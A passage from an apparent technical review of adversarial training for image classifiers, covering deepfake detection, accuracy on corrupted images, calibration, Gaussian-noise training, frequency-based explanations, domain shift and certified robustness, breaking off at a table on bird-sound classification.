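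Their detector estimates the directions along which an unmodified copy of CLIP mainly represents such content, and subtracts part of the features along those directions. After training on FaceForensics++, it had an AUC of 90.6% on single frames from Celeb-DF, compared with 83.2% for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP. EfficientNet reached 73.5% with adversarial blurring and additive examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reached 79.7%, but on a smaller version of Celeb-DF with 795 fake videos instead of 5,639.

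Training procedures differ between these papers, but pretraining seems to account for much of the improvement, since ordinary fine-tuned CLIP beats both older methods. The comparison also shows a limit of adversarial training, because adversarial blurring leaves a face recognisable and so is unlikely to remove identity as a shortcut.

Some detectors are trained with a different method that is also called "adversarial". In *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) train a bias classifier to identify an image's generator and content from a detector's features. They then train the feature extractor to make the bias classifier fail while still separating real from fake. The method leaves the images unchanged. As in domain-adversarial training, the adversary is a classifier that takes features as input, and it needs labels for the sources it is meant to identify.

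When trained on fakes from two older generators, this method averaged 90.0% accuracy across 15 test sets, 13 of them from unseen sources. A simple classifier on CLIP features averaged 76.4%. This supports the idea that removing generator-specific information helps, but it is not evidence about training on adversarial examples.

### What another task would need

The gain can carry over to another task only if a standard network relies on a shortcut that fails in the new data, and the attack can erase or reverse that shortcut within its limits. Small pixel changes can erase or reverse a faint checkerboard but not the green field behind a cow. Another cue must survive the attack and remain valid after the shift. Without one, the network either has nothing left to learn from, as with the wholly generated images, or relies on a different shortcut.

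The change must also leave the label correct. This is easy in forgery detection, because a blurred fake is still a fake, whereas blurring a photograph of a bird might remove the markings that identify its species. A fake with its most obvious artefacts removed may also resemble the output of a better forgery method, in which case the adversary has produced something like the future test data. Small pixel changes rarely achieve this when the shift is, for example, from photographs to sketches.

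Even when all these conditions hold, ordinary augmentation may be enough if the researcher knows in advance what the shift will be. Augmenting with JPEG compression, for example, was nearly enough for compressed videos. Adversarial training is more useful when the shortcut is small but unknown, because the detector's gradient can be used to find it.

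## Does adversarial training help with noise, blur and other image corruptions?

Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget makes classifiers much more accurate on noisy, blurred and compressed versions of small images, but less accurate on foggy or low-contrast ones. On larger photographs the average gain is only about one point, and the budgets researchers normally use for security greatly reduce accuracy. Well-chosen ordinary data augmentation usually does better, although adding adversarial training to it often gains another point or two.

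### Two conflicting results

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for a standard network. Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of the average because they also tested networks trained on it. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 51.1% to 80.2% on glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, and from 59.3% to 82.8% on shot noise, the speckle of a photograph taken in poor light. But it lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 72.7% in fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% at reduced contrast.

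In the mildest fog, the adversarially trained network was 8 percentage points behind, roughly the same as its deficit on clean images. In the thickest fog, it was 32 points behind (44.2% against 76.6%), so its lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap.

Even the overall gain depends on the metric. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0%, but also raised mean corruption error, where lower is better, from 100 to 108. This metric divides the error on each type of corruption by a baseline network's error. Here the baseline is the standard network instead of AlexNet, so corruptions that the standard network handles well get great weight. Errors on brightened images rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6, while errors on glass blur fell from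 43.2% to 19.8%, a far bigger change in accuracy but a ratio of 0.46.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training clearly reduced average accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for the larger ResNet-152. The ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6% in fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% at low contrast. Adversarial training did help with some corruptions, improving the ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.8% to 53.4% on pixelated images and from 26.8% to 30.8% on glass blur.

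### Choosing a smaller budget

Kireev and colleagues pointed out that earlier comparisons had used publicly available robust networks without adjusting the perturbation budget. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets. Standard training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and ℓ∞ training gave 73.8% at the usual budget of 8/255 but 82.7% at 1/255. The best ℓ2 budget, 0.1, gave 83.4%, with clean accuracy of 93.6% compared with 95.1% for standard training.

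The next table gives their accuracy in per cent for different ℓ2 budgets, where a budget of 0 is standard training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
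| Fog | 88.5 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Low contrast | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Researchers commonly use a perturbation budget of 0.5 to defend against ℓ2 attacks, but average accuracy on corrupted images is then 4 points lower than with a budget of 0.1. The best budget is small for frost and larger for glass blur. For fog and low contrast, every budget lowers accuracy. Even a budget of 0.01 lowered it by 1.8 points for fog and 4.1 points for low contrast.

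Even at the same budget of 8/255, Ford and colleagues found a gain and Kireev and colleagues found a slight loss, probably because Ford and colleagues used a much larger network and different training settings. When Kireev and colleagues used the larger network and tuned the budgets, they reached 84.8% with ℓ∞ training and 85.5% with ℓ2 training, compared with 75.6% for standard training.

On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, tuning the perturbation budget removed the losses but left only small gains. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and 48.4% with ℓ2 training. Some of the budgets tried were close to zero, where adversarial training is almost the same as standard training, so the best budget was very unlikely to do much worse than standard training. ℓ2 training gained 2.5 points at the harshest corruption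 severity and lost 0.8 at the mildest.

Kireev and colleagues chose each budget by accuracy on the test corruptions, which could have inflated the results. The final accuracies were the same when they used four other corruptions to choose it.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it assigns 90% probability to each of 100 predictions but only 75 are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

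On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues measured a calibration error of 16.6% for standard training, 10.8% for ℓ∞ training and 10.5% for ℓ2 training. The improvement remained after temperature rescaling, a standard correction that uses one factor to make all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ℓ2 training had a slightly higher calibration error than standard training, at 3.7% compared with 2.9%.

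The benefit was much weaker on ImageNet-100. ℓ∞ training increased the calibration error on corrupted images from 10.0% to 12.4%. ℓ2 training reduced it to 9.4%, but was no better than standard training after temperature rescaling. Calibration is also not very informative without accuracy, because a classifier that assigns every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set but useless.

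### Comparison with Gaussian noise

An alternative that needs less computation is to add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the training images. When Kireev and colleagues did this to every CIFAR-10 training image with σ = 0.05, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%, lower than with ℓ2 adversarial training. The network had overfitted to one noise level. Its loss was lowest on test images with σ just under 0.05, and was higher even on images with less noise.

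This happens because Gaussian noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.05 nearly always has an ℓ2 length of about 0.05 × √3072, or 2.8. The noisy copies of an image therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere centred on the clean image, and training on them doesn't ensure a low loss inside the sphere. Adversarial training instead searches the whole ball around the image for the point with the highest loss.

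Leaving half of the images in each batch clean largely prevents this overfitting. With noise of σ = 0.1 added to the other half, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose to 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Mixing in clean images did not improve adversarial training, which did not overfit in this way.

However, the comparison favours Gaussian noise because it is one of the 15 test corruptions and resembles two others. The table shows average accuracies in per cent, calculated from the figures Kireev and colleagues give for individual corruptions.

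| Type of corruption | Standard | ℓ2 adversarial | Gaussian noise on all images | Gaussian noise on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 corruptions) | 52.9 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 89.8 |
| Blur (4) | 74.8 | 83.2 | 75.7 | 83.3 |
| Weather and brightness (4) | 86.3 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| Contrast, distortion, pixelation and JPEG (4) | 79.2 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| All 12 except noise | 80.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 | 83.9 |

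On corruptions other than noise, adversarial training performs about as well as training with Gaussian noise added to half the images. It does so without training on images that resemble the test corruptions, which is some evidence that it does more than reproduce those corruptions during training.

On ImageNet, training with Gaussian noise is clearly better than adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to half of the images gave 55.2% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet in the same way and found that the noise level mattered a lot. At the best setting, σ = 0.5, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. With the noise corruptions left out of the benchmark, it still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

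### How a tiny budget protects against large noise

The image changes used in adversarial training are far smaller than the corruptions it helps with. An ℓ∞ attack of 1/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ2 distance of at most √3072/255, or 0.22. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves it about 5.5, roughly 25 times as far. In CIFAR-10-C, the average distance ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightening.

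For Gaussian noise, the reason is the one that Ford and colleagues gave: very little of the noise points towards the boundary. If the boundary is flat near an image x, the distance from x to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The number of pixel values does not appear in the formula, because the part of the noise that points at the boundary has standard deviation σ however many other directions there are.

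Suppose that the boundary is 0.05 from an image and the noise has σ = 0.1. The boundary is then half a standard deviation away, and the network misclassifies 31% of the noisy copies. If adversarial training moves the boundary out by 0.1, to 0.15, the error rate falls to 6.7%. The noise has length 5.5, but only its component perpendicular to the boundary can push the image across. That component has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is as large as the training budget.

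Ford and colleagues checked the formula on trained networks, because real boundaries are not flat. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated from it most, with errors further away than predicted.

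They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from a misclassified input. A network can therefore resist sizeable attacks on most noisy images only if it misclassifies very few of them.

However, the theorem concerns attacks on noisy images, and a network can resist small attacks on clean images without handling noise well. For example, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes but not larger ones. Rounding works on handwritten digits because nearly every pixel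 is already black or white.

### Why fog and low contrast are different

Blur and fog do not change an image in random directions, so the results for these corruptions need another explanation. Yin and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of regular waves, from low frequencies (broad areas) to high frequencies (fine detail).

In one experiment, researchers added one wave at a time, with an ℓ2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 test images and recorded how often a standard network and an adversarially trained one misclassified them. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more resistant to high frequencies but slightly less resistant to the very lowest. With stronger noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained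 one.

Most of the energy in a natural image is at low frequencies, so small attacks mainly disturb the high frequencies and the network learns to rely less on them, as Gavrikov and colleagues also argued. Even a large change to the high frequencies then has little effect on the network's output. This may be why adversarial training protects against blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which mostly alter fine detail, even when they change the image by far more than the attack budget.

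Fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies, which the adversarially trained network relies on more. Reduced contrast also shrinks every difference between pixels. Suppose it reduces the step in brightness at an edge from 100/255 to 10/255. An attack of 8/255 could remove the smaller step by raising the dark side and lowering the bright side, so a network trained against such attacks has learned not to rely on steps of that size. An attack of 1/255 could only reduce the step to 8/255. This fits Kireev and colleagues' finding that the harm increases with the budget.

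Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by placing a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network and training it in the standard way. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 77.3% to 83.0%, 2 points higher than with adversarial training, but accuracy on fog images fell from 90.0% to 81.9%. Much of adversarial training's benefit on corrupted images may therefore come from ignoring fine detail. The filter cannot replace adversarial training as a defence against attacks, because an attacker can still find errors at the remaining frequencies.

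Frequency does not fully explain how well a network handles corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average mix of frequencies as the fog corruption. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in an image.

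Training on more varied image changes worked better. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of ordinary image operations, reached 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 94.6% in fog. It did so even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations to avoid training on the test corruptions.

### Training against changes measured by perception

The ℓ2 norm is a poor measure of how much a corruption alters what an image looks like. In CIFAR-10-C, the average ℓ2 length of the elastic distortion falls from 7.37 at the mildest severity to 4.76 at the harshest. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead compares two images by the activations they produce inside a trained network:

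d(x, x′)² = Σ αₗ · ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖₂²

Here φₗ(x) is the output of layer l for image x, and the weights αₗ are fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracks a standard network's error rates across corruption severities better than ℓ2 length does, except for noise.

Finding the worst image within an LPIPS limit is slow because computing LPIPS distance requires a neural network. Kireev and colleagues therefore developed RLAT (relaxed LPIPS adversarial training), which adds a separate, limited change to the output of each of several layers without requiring that any real image could produce those changes. One gradient step is enough to find them all.

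RLAT reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, only 0.7 and 0.4 points above ℓ2 training. Three repeated runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the gain there is probably real. Most of it comes from the noise corruptions. Accuracy on fog and contrast was slightly lower than with ℓ2 training.

Training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 9.4 for Fast PAT, an earlier perceptual method that follows the LPIPS limit more closely. Fast PAT scored 45.2% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, but its developers had trained that network to resist attacks, and Kireev and colleagues lacked the resources to tune it for corruptions.

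### Learning the worst kind of noise

Rusak and colleagues kept the adversary but took away its ability to tailor a change to each image. In their adversarial noise training (ANT), a small generator network learns a distribution of noise that raises the classifier's loss as much as possible on average:

min over θ, max over φ of E [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ drawn from p_φ and ‖δ‖₂ = ε

The parameters φ define the noise distribution p_φ, and ε fixes the length of the noise vector. In the simplest version, the generator produces the noise for each pixel independently, so it can control how often large and small values occur but cannot create spatial patterns. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% receives noise from the current generator, and 20% receives noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to their noise too.

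The learned noise was more damaging than Gaussian noise, fooling a standard ResNet-50 at a median length of 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise had to reach a length of 137 to fool the classifier after ANT, compared with 75 after ordinary Gaussian training.

On ImageNet-C, ANT reached 51.1% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for the best Gaussian training. Without the noise corruptions, the figures were 47.7% and 47.1%, a gain of only 0.6 points. A version of ANT that could produce small patterns of 3 by 3 pixels did better on snow, which looks somewhat like such noise, but its average across the non-noise corruptions was no higher than that of Gaussian training.

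### Adding adversarial training to other augmentation

AugMix applies several chains of ordinary image operations to a picture and blends the results. On its own, it beat every form of adversarial training that Kireev and colleagues tried, but combining the two methods worked well. Accuracies are in per cent. The consistency term is an extra loss that encourages the model to give the same answer for different versions of one image.

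| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| RLAT | 84.1 | 48.8 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 52.3 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 88.5 | 54.8 |
| AugMix with consistency term | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with consistency term and RLAT | 89.6 | 61.1 |

On ImageNet-100, RLAT added 1.3 points to standard training and 2.5 to AugMix, so it evidently does more than duplicate AugMix's effect. It also added 0.6 points to ANT. These gains don't depend on the perceptual distance, since ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training combined with AugMix reached 88.3% on CIFAR-10-C. AdvProp also helps on ImageNet-C, and its accuracy in fog was 88.2%, almost as high as the standard network's.

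### Recent results

Researchers still tend to design newer methods for security and test them on corruptions as an extra. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues compared their method, which averages networks trained on clean and adversarial images, with other forms of adversarial training. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent, for a small ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-32-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet | CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100-C, WideResNet |
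|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 75.2 | 74.8 | 41.4 | 42.1 |
| Clean and adversarial images mixed | 75.2 | 76.3 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 44.2 | 46.6 |
| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 77.7 | 79.3 | 48.5 | 50.6 |
| Generalist, clean, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 49.1 | 51.1 |

The gain over plain adversarial training is 2.6 to 9 points. The comparison includes no standard network, so it does not show how much adversarial training itself contributes. Wang and colleagues describe the results as accuracy at the harshest severity, but they look more like averages over all five severities, since even the tuned ℓ∞ network of Kireev and colleagues scored only 71.2% at the harshest one. If they are averages, plain adversarial training is about level with the standard ResNet-18 of Kireev and colleagues, who beat the best Generalist ResNet-18 by more than 5 points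 just by reducing the ℓ2 budget to 0.1.

*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports a smaller improvement for a method that organises a network's features around a typical example of each class. All the methods compared were adversarially trained. The new method was the most accurate on CIFAR-10-C, 0.57 points ahead of plain adversarial training, which came second.

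The largest recent gains are still the ones Mouton and colleagues found on medical images. They cautioned that augmentation aimed at corruptions might narrow the gap, and the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet support this.

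## Does adversarial training help with images from new sources or in new styles?

Adversarial training generally does not make classifiers more accurate on photographs from new sources. It helped one network recognise paintings and other renditions, and it improved the classification of bird sounds recorded in the field. But in tests on four image collections, each with one domain held out of training, it lowered accuracy on all four. Larger and more varied training data has a better record, although its gains are uneven too.

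### New photographs of familiar classes

Taori and colleagues compared 78 standard ImageNet networks with 86 that had some intervention for robustness, such as adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data. Among the standard networks, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00), and most of the interventions left networks close to the same trend. Above 76% clean accuracy, the main exceptions were networks trained on more data, and the best of these scored only about two points higher on ImageNet-V2 than the trend predicted.

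Adversarial training would need far more than that to make up for its lower clean accuracy. Gavrikov and colleagues' ResNet-50, for example, would need about 13 points.

Lower clean accuracy reduces accuracy on ImageNet-A even more. Taori and colleagues found that each point of ImageNet accuracy above that of a standard ResNet-50 adds at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Most adversarially trained ResNets are below that level, where ImageNet-A scores are close to chance, so the test is little help in judging how they handle unusual photographs.

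The clearest benefit was on video, where a network gets credit for a frame only if it also classifies the neighbouring frames correctly, up to ten on either side. Adversarially trained networks were more consistent from frame to frame, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But they were also consistently wrong more often, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on these tests than the standard versions.

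### Paintings, sculptures and sketches

The results are better on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions. The highest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues report there for a network without extra data is 22.7 points. That network was trained against PGD attacks and had additional layers that filter noise from its internal features. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, meaning it was that much more accurate on the renditions than the network without the intervention. If the latter lay on the trend line, about 17 of the 22.7 points only offset lower clean accuracy, and the other 5.7 were a gain in accuracy on the renditions.

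AdvProp had an effective robustness of 7.5 points, compared with 11.2 points for a combination of two kinds of ordinary augmentation, DeepAugment and AugMix. However, AdvProp's accuracy of 57.8% was the highest of any network trained without extra data.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods on real shifts in style, blur, location and camera operation. Some methods consistently helped when the shift affected texture and local image statistics, but not with other shifts, such as a change of geographic location. This may be why adversarial training, which reduces reliance on texture, helps more with new styles than with new sources. A painting of a dog has the wrong texture but roughly the right outline, whereas a new photograph of a dog has the same kind of texture as the training images, so relying less on texture helps less with the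 photograph.

If this explanation is right, adversarial training should also help with sketches, but the evidence that it does is weak. Gavrikov and colleagues found that it left accuracy on sketches almost unchanged. ImageNet-Sketch is a harder test, with 50,000 black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). Taori and colleagues found that results on ImageNet-Sketch broadly follow the same pattern as those on other new sources, with extra training data giving the most robustness. The evidence that adversarial training helps with new styles therefore depends heavily on ImageNet-R and on a small number of networks.

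### Trends across hundreds of adversarially trained networks

*OODRobustBench*, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers many more adversarially trained networks. It has results for 706 networks, of which 635 were trained on CIFAR-10 and 56 on ImageNet against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. Its 23 dataset shifts are 15 corruptions and four natural shifts each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The natural shifts for ImageNet are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. For CIFAR-10 they are two repetitions of the original collection process (CIFAR10.1 and CIFAR10.2), shrunken ImageNet photographs (CINIC) and shrunken renditions (CIFAR10-R).

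The overall score gives corruptions and natural shifts equal weight:

shifted accuracy = ½ (average over corruptions and severities + average over natural shifts)

The next table gives results, in per cent, for five ImageNet networks from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). All five were trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, the same budget that Li and colleagues used for testing.

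| Network | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 70.9 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 14.1 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 72.8 | 39.9 | 45.9 | 18.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.7 | 43.1 | 56.0 | 21.7 |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 78.9 | 45.8 | 59.8 | 23.6 |

Accuracy on shifted images rises with accuracy on clean ones, but architecture has some effect of its own. ViT-B is 1.9 points ahead of ResNet-152 on clean images but 5.5 points ahead on shifted ones. The table includes no networks with standard training, so it can help readers choose among adversarially trained networks, but it doesn't show whether adversarial training helps.

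Under most of the shifts, a straight line relating clean accuracy to shifted accuracy explained more than 90% of the variation (R² above 0.9). The relationship was weaker for CIFAR10-R, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and low contrast, and it weakened further when Li and colleagues removed the poorer networks. The networks that fall far from the line are therefore mostly strong ones with varied training methods. On ImageNet-A, the line probably also fits badly because accuracy rises suddenly above the level of a ResNet-50.

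For some corruptions, adversarial training made accuracy on shifted data much easier to predict. Under Gaussian noise, R² was close to 0 for standard CIFAR-10 networks and 0.84 for adversarially trained ones. Standard networks vary greatly in how badly noise affects them, and adversarial training removes much of that variation. This helps people who have no shifted test data choose between networks, even where adversarial training doesn't improve accuracy.

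### Large and small budgets on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, a network can do well on shifted images without resisting strong attacks. In the next table, effective robustness is measured relative to the trend among adversarially trained networks, not standard ones. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| Training and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
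|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-18 | 83.4 | 49.4 | 64.6 | −1.1 |
| TRADES with 50 million generated images, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.2 | 70.7 | 76.0 | – |
| Attacks on colour, ResNet-50 | 93.4 | 8.5 | 78.0 | +2.8 |
| Small-budget method of Kireev and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 94.7 | 0.1 | 80.3 | +4.0 |
| CARD-Deck, built from compressed networks | 96.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 | +5.4 |

The small-budget network has almost no resistance to attacks of 8/255, but it is 4.3 points more accurate on shifted images than the highly robust WideResNet. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher, which corresponds to about 1.4 points of shifted accuracy on the trend line, so most of its lead on shifted images has another cause.

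The smaller perturbation budget is one possible explanation, but the two networks also differ in architecture, size, training images, augmentation and how the training attacks measure distance. Kireev and colleagues designed their method for corruptions, which make up half of the shifted score. The entry may also benefit from AugMix, which they used in their best networks. A fair test would compare standard, small-budget and large-budget training on one architecture with the same data, and would report natural shifts separately. The strongest network in the table, CARD-Deck, comes from research on OOD generalisation and is not a defence against attacks.

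### Domains held out of training

*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) provides the controlled comparison that the benchmark lacks. The researchers trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on all but one domain of a dataset and tested it on the remaining domain, leaving out each domain in turn. For adversarial training, they gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on images altered by a five-step PGD attack of 2/255.

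Two of the four datasets, PACS and OfficeHome, contain images in different styles. VLCS combines photographs from four sources, and TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at different locations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs. The attacks use AutoAttack at 2/255.

| Dataset and training | Seen domains | Unseen domain | Seen domains, attacked | Unseen domain, attacked |
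|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, standard | 94.7 | 80.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| PACS, adversarial | 92.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome, standard | 77.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OfficeHome, adversarial | 72.0 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS, standard | 84.3 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VLCS, adversarial | 79.7 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita, standard | 86.7 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TerraIncognita, adversarial | 71.6 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |

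Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the unseen domain by about 5 points on PACS and VLCS, 7 on OfficeHome and 17 on TerraIncognita. On all four datasets, accuracy fell more on the unseen domain than on the seen ones. On PACS, where the domains differ in style, it fell 5.0 points on the unseen domain and 1.9 on the seen ones. TRADES, which gave more protection against attacks, reduced accuracy further on three of the four datasets.

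The PACS result seems to conflict with the gain on ImageNet-R, since both involve a change of style. One possible reason is that a network trained on the three styles in PACS already learns not to depend on photographic texture, so adversarial training has less to correct than in a network trained only on photographs. This would explain the lack of a gain on PACS, but not the size of the loss.

### Does resistance to attack survive the shift?

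Adversarial training clearly helps classifiers resist attacks in new conditions. In the experiments of Alhamoud and colleagues, standard networks had almost no robustness to attacks on unseen domains, while adversarially trained ones kept an accuracy of 34 to 57% on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, TerraIncognita, accuracy under attack at an unseen location was only 4%. The network classified only 27.5% of unattacked photographs there correctly, so little robustness was possible. Greater robustness on the seen domains also came with greater robustness on the unseen one.

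They report a similar result for a medical dataset with a real distribution shift. Adding adversarial examples to training greatly improved robustness in the new setting and had little effect on clean accuracy.

ImageNet networks still lose most of their resistance to attack on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that, when networks were tested on such images, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet networks. On CIFAR10-R, it fell by 38 points.

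They also observed that the most robust networks lose the most robustness under dataset shift, and concluded that progress on ordinary images brings diminishing returns on shifted ones. This is true in percentage points but misleading when the loss is measured as a proportion. The best CIFAR-10 network in their main table lost 37% of its robustness, while the worst lost 42%, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%. The best network was 27 points more robust than the worst on ordinary images and 19 points more robust on shifted ones, so most of its advantage remained.

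Li and colleagues extended the trend lines to a hypothetical network that resists every attack on ordinary images. Its accuracy under attack would be 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images with ℓ∞ attacks, and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These limits are rough, particularly for ImageNet, where the line extends far beyond the best real network, which has only 59.8% accuracy under attack on ordinary images. Gains can be much smaller for individual shifts. For example, ten more points of accuracy under attack on ordinary ImageNet images bring only about one more point on foggy images.

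Robustness can also drop sharply. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack fell by 46 points when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average fall of 9. Three other networks trained with the same method did not have this problem, but networks trained with AutoAugment or a related augmentation method consistently did. The cause is unknown.

Alhamoud and colleagues also tested certified robustness, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses the top class with probability p₁ and the next with probability p₂, no ℓ2 change shorter than

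R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter the answer. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.32. The guarantee applies to any image, but on an unfamiliar one the network may be less certain, which makes R smaller, or may be certain of the wrong class.

On PACS, certified robustness carried over to unseen domains, and a transformer retained more of it than a ResNet-50. Visual similarity between domains did not predict how much robustness carried over. Photographs were the least similar to the other domains by a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, yet robustness carried over to them best. This may be because ImageNet pretraining had already exposed the networks to photographs.

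### Bird sounds as images

The best evidence that adversarial training can improve accuracy under a natural shift comes from audio. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on spectrograms, images that show the strength of each frequency in a sound over time. The training recordings mostly featured one clearly audible bird. The test recordings came from fixed microphones in the field and included background noise and several species calling at once.

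The two networks have the same ConvNeXt backbone. Unlike the plain version, AudioProtoPNet classifies a sound by its similarity to learned examples of each species. The score is mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that do not, averaged over species. A perfect score is 1. Each column of the table is for either standard or adversarial training.

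| Test set | ConvNeXt, standard | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, standard | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
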